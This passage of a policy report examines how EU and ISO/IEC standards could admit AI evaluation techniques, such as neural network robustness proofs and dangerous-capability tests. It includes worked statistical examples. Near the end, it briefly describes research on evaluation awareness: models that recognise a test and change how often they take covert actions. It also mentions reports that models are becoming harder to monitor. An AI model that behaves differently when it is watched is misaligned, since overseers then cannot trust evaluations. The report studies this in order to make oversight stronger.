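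Occasional inspections may take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose 50 providers rely on a flawed technique, and authorities inspect a random 2% of systems each year. The chance that they inspect none of the 50 in the first year is about 36% (0.98^50). Even if they inspect one, they may miss the flaw.

JTC 21 therefore needs to write more detailed conditions than the DO-333 subgroup did. DO-333 could leave applicants and authorities to work out what counts as a justified assumption, but a provider that assesses itself has an incentive to choose the least demanding interpretation. For a proof about a neural network, the standard could require the provider to keep the exact network, the property, the assumptions and a proof that a separate program can check. An authority could then repeat the check years later, even if the provider had stopped using the original tool.

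### Four places for a technique

JTC 21 can put a technique in one of four places, with different legal effects.

| Place | What it means for providers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | They must use the technique to get the presumption | It may not work on their systems |
| Permitted option with conditions | They get the presumption with this technique or another permitted one | They judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions |
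| Informative annex | They can learn about the technique, but using it earns no presumption | They may mistake a mention for acceptance |
| Separate document | The same, and the committee can revise it without reopening the standard | They may never read it |

Two hypothetical companies sell software that scores job applications. The first uses a small neural network with 12 numerical inputs, such as years of experience. A verifier can prove that one extra month of experience never changes an applicant's score by more than two points. The second uses a large language model that reads the whole application, and this model is too complex for current verifiers.

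If the standard required a proof, a company that could not produce a useful one would lose this route to a presumption of conformity, or it might prove something trivial about a small part of its system to satisfy the clause. If the standard made proof optional, a company with a useful proof could replace some of its tests, and other companies could use a testing method the standard also allowed. DO-333 works this way, since it does not require anyone to use formal methods.

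A permitted option needs conditions that a provider can apply without asking anyone. If researchers don't yet know when a technique fails, the committee can't write those conditions, so the technique fits better in an informative annex or a separate document. A technique is a stronger candidate for a permitted option if its limits are clear, even if few companies have used it.

Mistakes are easier to fix in a separate document. JTC 21 is already preparing one such document, a technical report that explains how its standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this report as informative and notes that it will not lead to a presumption of conformity. A similar report on neural network verification could contain worked examples and known failures, and JTC 21 could update it as tools change.

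The committee can't turn such a report into a means of compliance just by mentioning it in a standard. Under the Commission's request, the committee may not claim that a clause covers legal requirements if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses them. It would have to put the report's specifications in the harmonised standard, where reviewers and the public could examine them.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

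Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate obligations. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. Instead, it points companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity.

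Under the Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, signatories' model evaluations should be at least state of the art. Signatories choose the methods, and the chapter's examples include benchmarks, red teaming and studies of whether people perform a dangerous task better with the model's help. The methods should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and evaluators should try hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities to match what a likely misuser could achieve. Signatories should also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions such as when they can't find anyone qualified.

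In the Commission's request for high-risk standards, "state of the art" refers to accepted good practice, which gives JTC 21 a reason to leave experimental techniques out. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the term for the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so signatories may have to use techniques that no standards committee would yet admit. The Code's definition makes sense for models whose abilities change every few months, but a company can't be sure in advance that its evaluation will be good enough.

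The Code also leaves room for alternative methods. It states that if a provider can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance and consider adopting it. A company that doesn't sign the Code can still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. An applicant with an alternative method under DO-178B is in a similar position, and in both cases there are no agreed criteria for judging the alternative.

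Signatories must also arrange some internal checking. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which providers assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. If different people own a risk and provide the assurance, someone other than the evaluation's sponsor should at least look at the results.

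Outside checking became more likely on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict them or take them off the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

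So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

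They are right that legal powers won't reveal a badly run evaluation unless someone uses them. Still, a Commission expert is currently more likely to examine evidence about a frontier model than an inspector is to examine evidence about a hiring tool, because there are far fewer frontier models. The Commission could use what it learns to prepare a standards request. Publishing which evaluation methods it found convincing, without disclosing dangerous details, would also help.

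### Sandboxes as pilots

For high-risk systems, regulatory sandboxes are the closest equivalent to aviation's project-specific agreements. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed. Each member state should have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027.

At the end of the regulatory sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Under Article 57, the provider can use this report to help demonstrate compliance, and market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it positively into account. The provider must still go through the normal conformity assessment, so the report gives less certainty than the FAA's approval of an issue paper.

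A sandbox could test whether an immature technique can replace existing evidence. The company in the hiring example could run its proof alongside its usual tests, and the authority could plant a few errors in the network to see which method finds them. The authority would learn how much work the proof takes and which errors it misses. JTC 21 would get evidence from someone who wasn't selling the tool. Such evidence was hard to find when the DO-333 subgroup started work.

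JTC 21 may not see that evidence, because authorities can publish an exit report only if the provider agrees. They must report publicly on their sandboxes each year, but a summary of lessons may omit the details a committee needs. An authority that accepts a project to try out a verification technique should get the provider's consent to publication at the start, before anyone knows whether the trial has succeeded, because otherwise failures like Dassault's will probably stay private.

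A sandbox that opens in August 2027 has only four months before the first high-risk rules apply, so its results are more likely to influence the second version of a standard than the first.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that harmonised standards should be as open as other EU law because they are part of it. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

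The legal argument draws on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. It argued that drafts and minutes therefore have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

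The Commission argued that companies should play a central role in writing the standards because the work needs technical expertise and they will be the standards' main users. It also argued that companies don't dominate, citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It added that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

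The survey doesn't settle the matter. Its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' affiliations. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which was one of the complainant's main concerns. A headcount is also a poor measure of who does the drafting. An expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a standard can shape it more than several volunteers who attend the occasional meeting. This matters more because of the small drafting group from October 2025.

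Closer Commission involvement gives some protection. Seven officials had registered as observers in JTC 21 by the time of the reply. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management requirements, because it defined "risk" differently from the Act and its management system had a different purpose. These interventions suggest that the Commission examines the substance of standards, although a reviewer who knows the law well may still miss a flaw in a verification technique.

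The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies towards greater transparency and made several suggestions. The Commission's proposal to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation could bring a more lasting change. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), it would include new transparency and inclusivity requirements.

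For immature techniques, disclosing the drafters' affiliations matters more than publishing the minutes. Joyce's list of the DO-333 subgroup's members lets readers see which companies had a stake in the rules. JTC 21's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations. If a clause allows a particular kind of verifier to replace testing, the public should be able to find out whether the people who drafted the clause sell that kind of verifier.

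## Choosing an ISO/IEC document for frontier model evaluation

The European Commission has not requested standards for frontier models, so a shared method for evaluating them is more likely to come from an international committee. The obvious candidate is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 can publish four types of document, and a document's type determines whether a regulator or buyer can demand compliance with it.

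### Four types of document

The table follows the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the procedural rules that ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year.

| Type | Purpose | Vote to publish | Lifetime | What a regulator or buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Report (TR) | Information, such as a survey of the state of the art | Simple majority | First review within five years, then renewable | Cite it as background |
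| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | An urgent market need | Simple majority | Six years at most | Demand compliance, if it contains requirements |
| Technical Specification (TS) | A subject still under development | Two-thirds majority | First review within five years, then renewable | The same, with wider support for the text |
| International Standard | Rules or guidelines for common and repeated use | Approval after an additional enquiry stage | First review within five years, then renewable | The same, and base national rules on it |

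*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports that SC 42 has 45 participating countries, each with one vote. If 30 of them vote on a draft and 18 are in favour, the committee can publish it as a TR or a PAS, but a TS would need 20 votes in favour.

A Technical Report may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so a company cannot meaningfully claim to comply with one. A Publicly Available Specification or a Technical Specification may contain requirements, so a hospital buying a chatbot could require compliance with one in the contract. The contract should name the exact document, because ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject.

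World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on International Standards, but Roberts and Ziosi point out that the exceptions are broad, for example where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulator can therefore still reject an International Standard, and none of the four document types is a means of compliance until a regulator accepts it.

One advantage of a PAS for immature techniques is that it lapses automatically after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. The committee can confirm a TS repeatedly, for up to 12 years each time, so a TS on an abandoned technique could survive because nobody withdrew it.

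### A young technique in an International Standard

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a Technical Report giving an overview. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), published in August 2023, is a 23-page International Standard on formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ISO's list of SC 42 projects.

Formal proof therefore got the highest type of document before statistical testing did, even though statistical testing works on far larger networks. The introduction to Part 2 even describes formal methods for neural networks as "still an active field of investigation".

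SC 42 could probably agree on Part 2 because its firmest demands concern what users must state:

- They must describe the possible inputs by clearly defined attributes, such as the size of an image.
- For a stability claim, they must give the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold.
- For a sensitivity claim, they must give the range of inputs and the thresholds they checked.
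- If they compare two networks, both must perform the same task, and the proofs must cover the same inputs and have the same objective.

The last rule helps buyers. If one supplier proves that its image classifier is stable when every pixel changes by up to 1%, and another does so for 3%, the buyer can't conclude much until both have analysed the same range. But none of these rules sets a minimum range, so a supplier could prove stability for changes far too small to matter and still comply, provided it stated the range.

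Part 2 is less convincing on "relevance", which concerns the inputs that most influence an output. For example, an expert might check whether a network recognises a car by its wheels. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts may disagree about the results and suggests that they could vote. Another group might vote differently, so the result isn't repeatable.

The text also contains mistakes. It defines sensitivity as how much a network's output varies when its inputs change, then adds that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output when the input change is informative. It defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", although the term normally means an automatic search through a system's states. ISO and IEC can correct errors that might lead someone to apply a standard wrongly, as these might. The mistakes also suggest that few of the people who approved the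 document read its definitions carefully.

Part 2 offers little for frontier models. It describes self-attention, the core mechanism of language models, as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. Europe's JTC 21 collaborated on the standard, but the EU has not cited it, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The 42119 series on testing AI

SC 42's series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, consists of Technical Specifications so far. The table shows where each part stood in June 2026.

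| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Testing AI systems in general | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second draft awaiting approval |
| 7 | Red teaming | Early stage, registered in April 2025 |
| 8 | Text-based generative AI | Early stage |

In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2025) explains how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Testers first identify a system's risks and then choose tests that address them. For example, a bank worried that its fraud detector will get worse as customers' habits change might test it on recent transactions as well as old ones. Most of this is established practice, but it appears in a Technical Specification, while proof about neural networks has an International Standard. The type of document reflects how far a committee could agree on a text, and is a poor guide to how well a technique works.

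Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and "evaluation", which includes statistical analysis and benchmarking. The first draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) states that these methods complement testing and that no single approach suits all AI systems. It puts benchmarking in an informative annex. Countries voted on the draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. A second draft was registered for approval in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

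People outside the process can easily mistake a draft for a finished document. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops open benchmarks, announced that Parts 2 and 3 had reached the publication stage and that they cited its benchmarks as examples. Part 3 was still a draft months later. Being cited as an example also does not mean that a benchmark has itself passed any test.

SC 42 was more cautious about adapting benchmarks to a system's complexity and use. ISO/IEC's (2024) draft of TR 42106 set out to examine whether such "differentiated benchmarking" was feasible, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the report in July. A TR is the right place for this question because a feasibility study sets no requirements to comply with.

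### What Singapore's Part 8 would require

Part 8 is the closest to frontier model evaluation. It is a project for a TS, although *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release by the government agencies IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, calls it the first "international standard" for testing generative AI. A working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO/IEC's project page, but Part 8 doesn't impose any requirements yet.

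The proposal that ISO/IEC circulated for comment covers systems that answer text prompts with text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. It would explain how to run benchmarks and red teaming, interpret the results and document the work. The red teaming covers attacks through prompts but not attacks on the training data. Much of what frontier models now do as agents, such as operating a web browser, also seems to be outside the scope.

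The proposal describes a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that tells testers what to cover but gives no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore expect it to make results more reproducible and comparable, but leaving out figures partly conflicts with that aim. Two testers who see no failures might both report that a system passed, even if one tried 30 independent prompts, which rules out only failure rates above about 10%, and the other tried 3,000, which rules out rates above about 0.1%.

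Without setting any figure, Part 8 could require testers to report how many prompts they used, how they chose them, and what failure rate the results rule out. This would be better than requiring a minimum number of prompts, since 3,000 rewordings of one question are worth little more than the original.

### Singapore's pilots

Singapore had practical experience to draw on. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, by AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean AI testing body, describes a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. Parasoft tested code that NCS, an IT company, had reworked with AI, and checked it against NCS's usual security and coding requirements. AIDX tested applications from Synapxe and ultra mAInds against general benchmarks for harmful content.

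Testers in the pilot did not use benchmarks for risks specific to one application, such as a chatbot giving inaccurate or incomplete answers from a company's internal documents. A public benchmark can't contain questions about those documents. Testers used red teaming when they needed to vary their prompts creatively or hold longer conversations.

The Part 8 proposal also treats benchmarks and red teaming as complementary, and includes a plan to describe the limits of each. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore write that Part 8 builds on Singapore's testing toolkits and its Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The proposal refers to joint tests by government AI institutes in November 2024 and February 2025, and to software such as Inspect, a tool for testing language models.

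These pilots resemble Airbus's early trials of Caveat more than its work on the A380. People learned from the pilots how to carry out the tests on real products, but on the A380 an authority also accepted proof in place of required evidence. SC 42 would need cases like the A380 before it wrote rules on replacing one form of evidence with another.

It should also ask the sandbox's operators for examples of failures, especially cases where testers approved an application and users later found a serious fault. The named pilots tested finished applications, so they are weak evidence about how to measure a frontier model's capabilities.

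### Work outside ISO

The US is developing a separate standard on frontier risks. In June 2026, ANSI invited companies, researchers and civil society to join the project (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*). The standards developer INCITS is writing the standard, which covers the whole process of managing risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, including evaluation. INCITS can build on *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compared companies' frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and identified where they agree and differ.

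NIST's draft outline for a testing standard covers all kinds of AI. In a comment on it, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by frontier AI companies, says that, according to the outline, formal verification is often infeasible for large models. Evaluations of these models usually produce probability estimates instead of definite answers. The forum wants the eventual draft to go to SC 42.

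Government AI institutes have moved faster than the formal committees. Their network, which includes the EU and nine countries, began in 2024 and has finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI writes that the guidance covers elicitation and comparability, as well as defining an evaluation's purpose, choosing suitable benchmarks, keeping records and dealing with common technical faults. France's institute adds that evaluators should first identify which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. This is good advice for any test, and following it would expose evaluations that nobody intends to act on.

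*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes should have a central role in frontier standards, to keep the various efforts consistent. AISI itself is more modest, writing in October 2026 that it did not want to mandate requirements for developers. It also warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a standard that applied only to released models would address some of them too late.

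Governments can also evaluate models without publishing their methods. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the US government had completed a framework in August for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document or the metrics. Other institutes can't repeat such tests or compare their own results with them.

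### Should anyone standardise the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi think traditional standards bodies should not standardize frontier model evaluation. They interviewed 50 AI standards experts and used fairness in language models as a case study. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and by then the models have changed. In their view, standards bodies should therefore cover "trailing-edge" issues, on which people already agree, and leave detailed "leading-edge" methods to partners such as industry consortia and government institutes.

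Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first is for new organisations to replace the old ones, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, whereas AI companies have much less reason to agree on strict safety tests without outside pressure. The second is for ISO to make more use of the PAS and other fast procedures. They argue that these are still slow by AI standards, and that less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

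Standards committees are at risk of capture by large companies. Interviewees described Big Tech employees who spent 80 hours a week on standards, while experts from civil society struggled to find five. Some companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. Other developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, so the committees lacked some of the people who knew most about frontier models.

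The interviews are good evidence about how committees work, but fairness is an unusual subject. People disagree about what counts as a fair answer, whereas an evaluator can usually tell whether a model has broken into a test network. This part of the argument therefore applies poorly to tests of dangerous capabilities, but the argument about speed applies fully. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), repeats the findings on slow procedures and low adoption, but it cites the same interviews and so adds no independent support.

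The Frontier Model Forum agrees that frontier models are different but still wants international standards for them. It contrasts them with a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are well understood. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, so the forum asks for separate guidance in an appendix. It wants the standard to distinguish models from complete systems with safeguards, and to explain when evaluators need outside specialists such as virologists. It also asks NIST to clarify whether the tests are for development or for assessing conformity. This last request matters most for certification credit, since a test that helps a developer find faults may be too weak to prove compliance.

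The forum proposes that evaluators consider "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This could hide a growing danger if those tools include earlier AI models, because each new model may look harmless. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 4 percentage points, the total increase is 20 points, but each evaluation shows only 4. A standard should require a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a named year, alongside any comparison with current tools. The forum's members have a commercial interest here because their own models are being evaluated.

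Others want common tests soon. The Part 8 proposal says that methods are fragmented and that model developers are increasingly asking for standardisation. MLCommons argues that shared benchmarks would let developers, researchers and buyers in different countries compare systems, and would give small companies the same tests as large ones. These are real benefits, but MLCommons is also helping to write Part 8, which it describes as defining what makes a benchmark useful, so it is helping to set the criteria for its own products.

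### Reports, test content and pass marks

A committee can resolve much of this disagreement by distinguishing three things it could standardise: how evaluators report a test, which tasks the test contains, and what score is good enough.

The evidence for standardising reports is strong. Since the number of attempts alone can change a model's score, two honest evaluators could publish very different figures for the same model, and readers would have no idea why. SC 42 could publish a TS that requires evaluators to state:

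- the exact model version, and any tools or safeguards around it
- the decision that the evaluation should inform
- the number of tasks and attempts, including runs they discarded
- what they did to elicit the model's best performance, and any signs that it recognised the test
- how they graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong
- what they withheld, and who can inspect it

These items would remain useful as models and tasks change. A weak evaluation could still satisfy all of them, just as a trivial proof can satisfy 24029-2, but a regulator could see that the evaluation was weak.

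Test content is harder to standardise because it becomes outdated. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and newer models may solve all of them. A list of tasks in an International Standard could be useless before the standard's first review. The *ISO/IEC Directives* allow for a maintenance agency, a body that maintains a document needing frequent changes. SC 42 could put the rules for building and retiring test sets in the TS, and leave the tasks to such an agency or to the network of government institutes.

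The network's guidance on procedure could become an ISO document much sooner. A committee can adopt another organisation's published text as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) after an eight-week ballot. Critics could object that a PAS receives weaker scrutiny, so it should contain only recommendations. It would also expire automatically, which would force SC 42 to review the evidence again.

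An international pass mark has little support. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees cited an American rule of thumb that treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. If an employer interviews 50% of the men who apply and 41% of the women, the ratio is 82%, so the process passes. The interviewee said a system following this rule would be illegal in the UK.

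A pass mark that depends on other models' results can also move without anyone deciding to move it. The first version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, graded systems partly by comparing their violations with those of the best small open models of the time. This helps buyers choose between products, but a system can do well and still be unsafe if all the reference models are unsafe. Legislators and regulators should decide how much risk the public should accept, as they do in aviation.

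## An admission procedure, worked through on two AI techniques

No standards body has adopted the procedure below. It is inferred from the aviation precedents and current work on AI testing, and nobody has tried it as a whole. It applies when a company wants a technique's result to replace evidence that a standard requires, or to be the only evidence for a requirement. A company that uses the technique only to find bugs doesn't need the procedure.

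### Seven steps

| Step | The committee's choice | Sign that it chose badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact claim | Broad or narrow | People cite the result for something nobody checked |
| 2. Name the evidence to be replaced | One kind of test or a whole objective | Faults that the old test used to catch turn up in use |
| 3. List the assumptions and how to check each | The committee's list or the applicant's | Competent reviewers disagree about whether an assumption holds |
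| 4. Require pilots | By the technique's developers or by independent teams | Every published pilot is a success |
| 5. Qualify the tools | Test their answers or examine how they work | A tool gets a case with a known answer wrong |
| 6. Write limited credit with conditions | Detailed or general conditions | Many applicants ask for exceptions, or assessors disagree about the same evidence |
| 7. Set a review date and grounds for withdrawal | A fixed date or a review when problems arise | People know about a flaw, but the technique still earns credit |

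An engineer can prove, for example, that no pixel change of up to 1% alters the label a classifier gives a particular photo, but nobody can prove what a buyer would like to know, that the classifier is robust for every photo anyone might take. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the network of government AI institutes, says evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring and name what they leave out. Readers tend to forget such limits, so the applicant should repeat the full claim wherever it publishes the result.

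Replacing a whole objective saves more money than replacing one kind of test, but the applicant may lose a benefit that nobody wrote down. Airbus's tests, for example, happened to reveal hardware faults. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus started small, by replacing unit tests for parts of the A380's software, and later did the same on the A400M and A350.

A list of assumptions in the standard is easier for an inspector to use, but the committee can't foresee what every future technique will assume. It could write a minimum list and require applicants to add to it. Each entry needs a method of checking and the name of the person who checked it.

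A technique's developers already know how to use it, so they can run a pilot cheaply, but their success may not carry over to other teams. At least two independent teams should try it on different kinds of product, since Caveat worked for Airbus but failed on Dassault's hand-written code. They should register each pilot before it starts, so that failures stay on record. Teams running pilots on AI models also need enough access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper proposes access levels that match the EU's Code of Practice.

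Testing a tool on cases with known answers takes little effort, but it finds only the errors that somebody thought to test for. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an older certifier whose rounding errors made it treat tiny weights as if they had no effect, so it certified a toy network as robust against changes of any size. The network gives positive numbers one label and negative numbers another, so at 0 the smallest change can decide the label. A certifier whose program was formally verified correctly refused to certify that case. If a tool's result replaces tests, the committee should therefore ask for a verified tool, or for proofs that a separate program can check.

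The committee also faces a harder choice about how detailed to make the conditions. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, interviewed 18 people who worked with DO-178C or Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security. They argue that a flexible standard leaves room for innovation but makes it harder for evaluators to reach consistent verdicts. A committee can set strict conditions on the claim and its assumptions while leaving the choice of tool open.

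A fixed review date guarantees that somebody looks at the technique again, but a serious flaw needs attention sooner. Ferreira and colleagues note with alarm that vendors did not have to recertify security products that used a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. ISO/IEC reviews and the EU's procedure for withdrawing a citation are too slow for such cases. The standard could instead make credit conditional from the start, so that a tool gets no credit while it has an unresolved false proof on a public error list.

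### Robustness proofs for an image classifier

In this example, a neural network labels photos of railway rails as "cracked" or "intact". The developer currently tests it by adding random noise to photos and checking that the labels stay the same. The developer wants to replace these tests with proofs that no pixel change of up to 1% can alter the label. It draws 2,000 photos at random from a month of normal inspections and runs a verifier on each for up to ten minutes.

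These are the results:

| Result | Photos | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,700 | No permitted change alters the label |
| Timed out | 200 | Nothing either way |
| Counterexample | 100 | At least one permitted change alters the label |

The developer has proved robustness for 1,700 of 2,000 photos, or 85%. The true share is between 85%, if none of the 200 photos left undecided by timeouts is robust, and 95%, if all of them are. The developer might leave out the timeouts and report 1,700 of 1,800, or 94%. This would be a fair estimate only if the undecided photos resembled the others, and they probably don't, because photos near the boundary between two labels tend to be harder to decide.

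Leaving out the timeouts also rewards poor work. A developer who never searched for counterexamples would end up with 1,700 proofs and 300 undecided photos, and could report 100%. If the standard requires applicants to divide by all 2,000 photos, the score is 85% whether or not they search for counterexamples.

If the law required 90%, this result would neither meet the requirement nor show that the network fails it. The developer could give the verifier more time but should report both runs.

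Because the developer chose the photos at random, it can also claim with 95% confidence that the same verifier would prove robustness for at least 83% of all photos taken under the same conditions. This doesn't prove robustness for any particular new photo.

Before anyone grants credit, the developer has to check its assumptions:

- The camera's noise stays below 1%. Engineers can measure this, and if it reaches 2%, the proofs are about the wrong range.
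- The photos reach the network as the verifier assumed. If another program resizes them first, a proof about the resized pixels doesn't automatically cover noise in the original ones.
- The deployed network gives the same labels as the mathematical model. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known limit, as one way to make such proofs hold in practice.

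If these assumptions hold and the verifier is qualified, the developer should get credit for robustness near the 1,700 proved photos and may drop the noise tests for them. It keeps those tests for the 200 photos on which the verifier timed out, although passing them doesn't prove robustness. It must investigate the 100 counterexamples, starting with any in which a tiny change turns "cracked" into "intact". If it retrains the network to fix them, it has to rerun the verifier on all 2,000 photos.

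Combining proofs and tests is safer here than it was under DO-333, because a proof about one photo doesn't rely on any other photo, whereas a proof about one function relies on the functions it calls.

The proofs don't show that the labels are correct. If inspectors find that 50 of the 1,700 photos have the wrong label, the developer has proved that those mistakes persist under every permitted change, and only 1,650 photos (82.5%) are both correct and robust. The proofs also don't cover rain, a dirty lens or a new camera, which can change many pixels by far more than 1%. The developer still needs accuracy tests and a trial on real track, and the standard should name both so that nobody drops them because of the proofs.

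### A dangerous-capability test without a failure

Now suppose a developer wants to show that its language model can't break into company networks by itself. An outside evaluator sets 400 tasks, each on a different simulated network. A break-in counts as a failure, and none occurs. The usual formula for a run of tests without a failure gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.75% on the break-in rate.

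That limit holds only if the tasks represent real use. Perhaps the simulated networks resemble 90% of real ones, but the other 10% run old software that the evaluator didn't include. The model might get into all of those, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.7%. Criminals can also look for these easy targets and keep trying.

Preparing the test properly also uses up tasks. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keep 20 to 30% for the final result. An evaluator who started with 400 tasks might report on only 100, and a clean result on 100 tasks rules out only rates above 3%. The evaluator would need about 1,600 tasks to report on 400.

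When a model never succeeds, the evaluator also can't tell whether the adjustments helped. Adding easier tasks would make the result more informative. If the model solves most of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, it may have reached a real limit. If it fails tasks that older models solve, the evaluator should suspect the setup. NAAIMES warns, for example, that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, and recommends comparing early results with published scores.

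The 0.75% limit also depends on the model behaving the same way outside the test as in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence on this. In one set of experiments, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another study, such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Different kinds of evaluation awareness may also need different checks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind they measure.

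NAAIMES wants evaluators to report any signs that a model recognised the test, but a committee can't assume the condition holds just because the logs contain no such signs. There is also less agreed guidance for this case, because NAAIMES left tests of AI agents out of its first document, though it says many of the practices apply to them. AISI writes that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

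A standard could accept this result as showing that this version of the model, with the stated tools and effort, broke into none of 400 networks drawn from a described set. It should not accept the result as proof of the broader claim that the model can't break into networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

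A standards body could give this claim a little credit. A customer or a second assessor could rely on the result instead of running the same tasks, provided the evaluator was independent and kept full logs. The result should not replace safeguards, attacks by human specialists or monitoring after release. The credit should end when the developer changes the model or gives it new tools, or when someone finds a better way to draw out the capabilities of similar models.

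A break-in can give the standard stronger grounds for a decision than a clean result. One confirmed break-in on a realistic network could be enough to require tighter access controls.

### Models change faster than standards

Aviation took 19 years to get from DO-178B to DO-333, while AI companies release new models every few months. Ng Cher Pong, the head of Singapore's IMDA, told SC 42 in April that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", as Galvez reported in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (2026).

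However, drafting took up only a small part of those 19 years. More than 12 years passed before the committee first met. According to Joyce, the RTCA plenary approved the formal methods supplement about five years later, in 2010. An AI committee could start as soon as the first pilot projects have results, and publish the rules for each technique separately.

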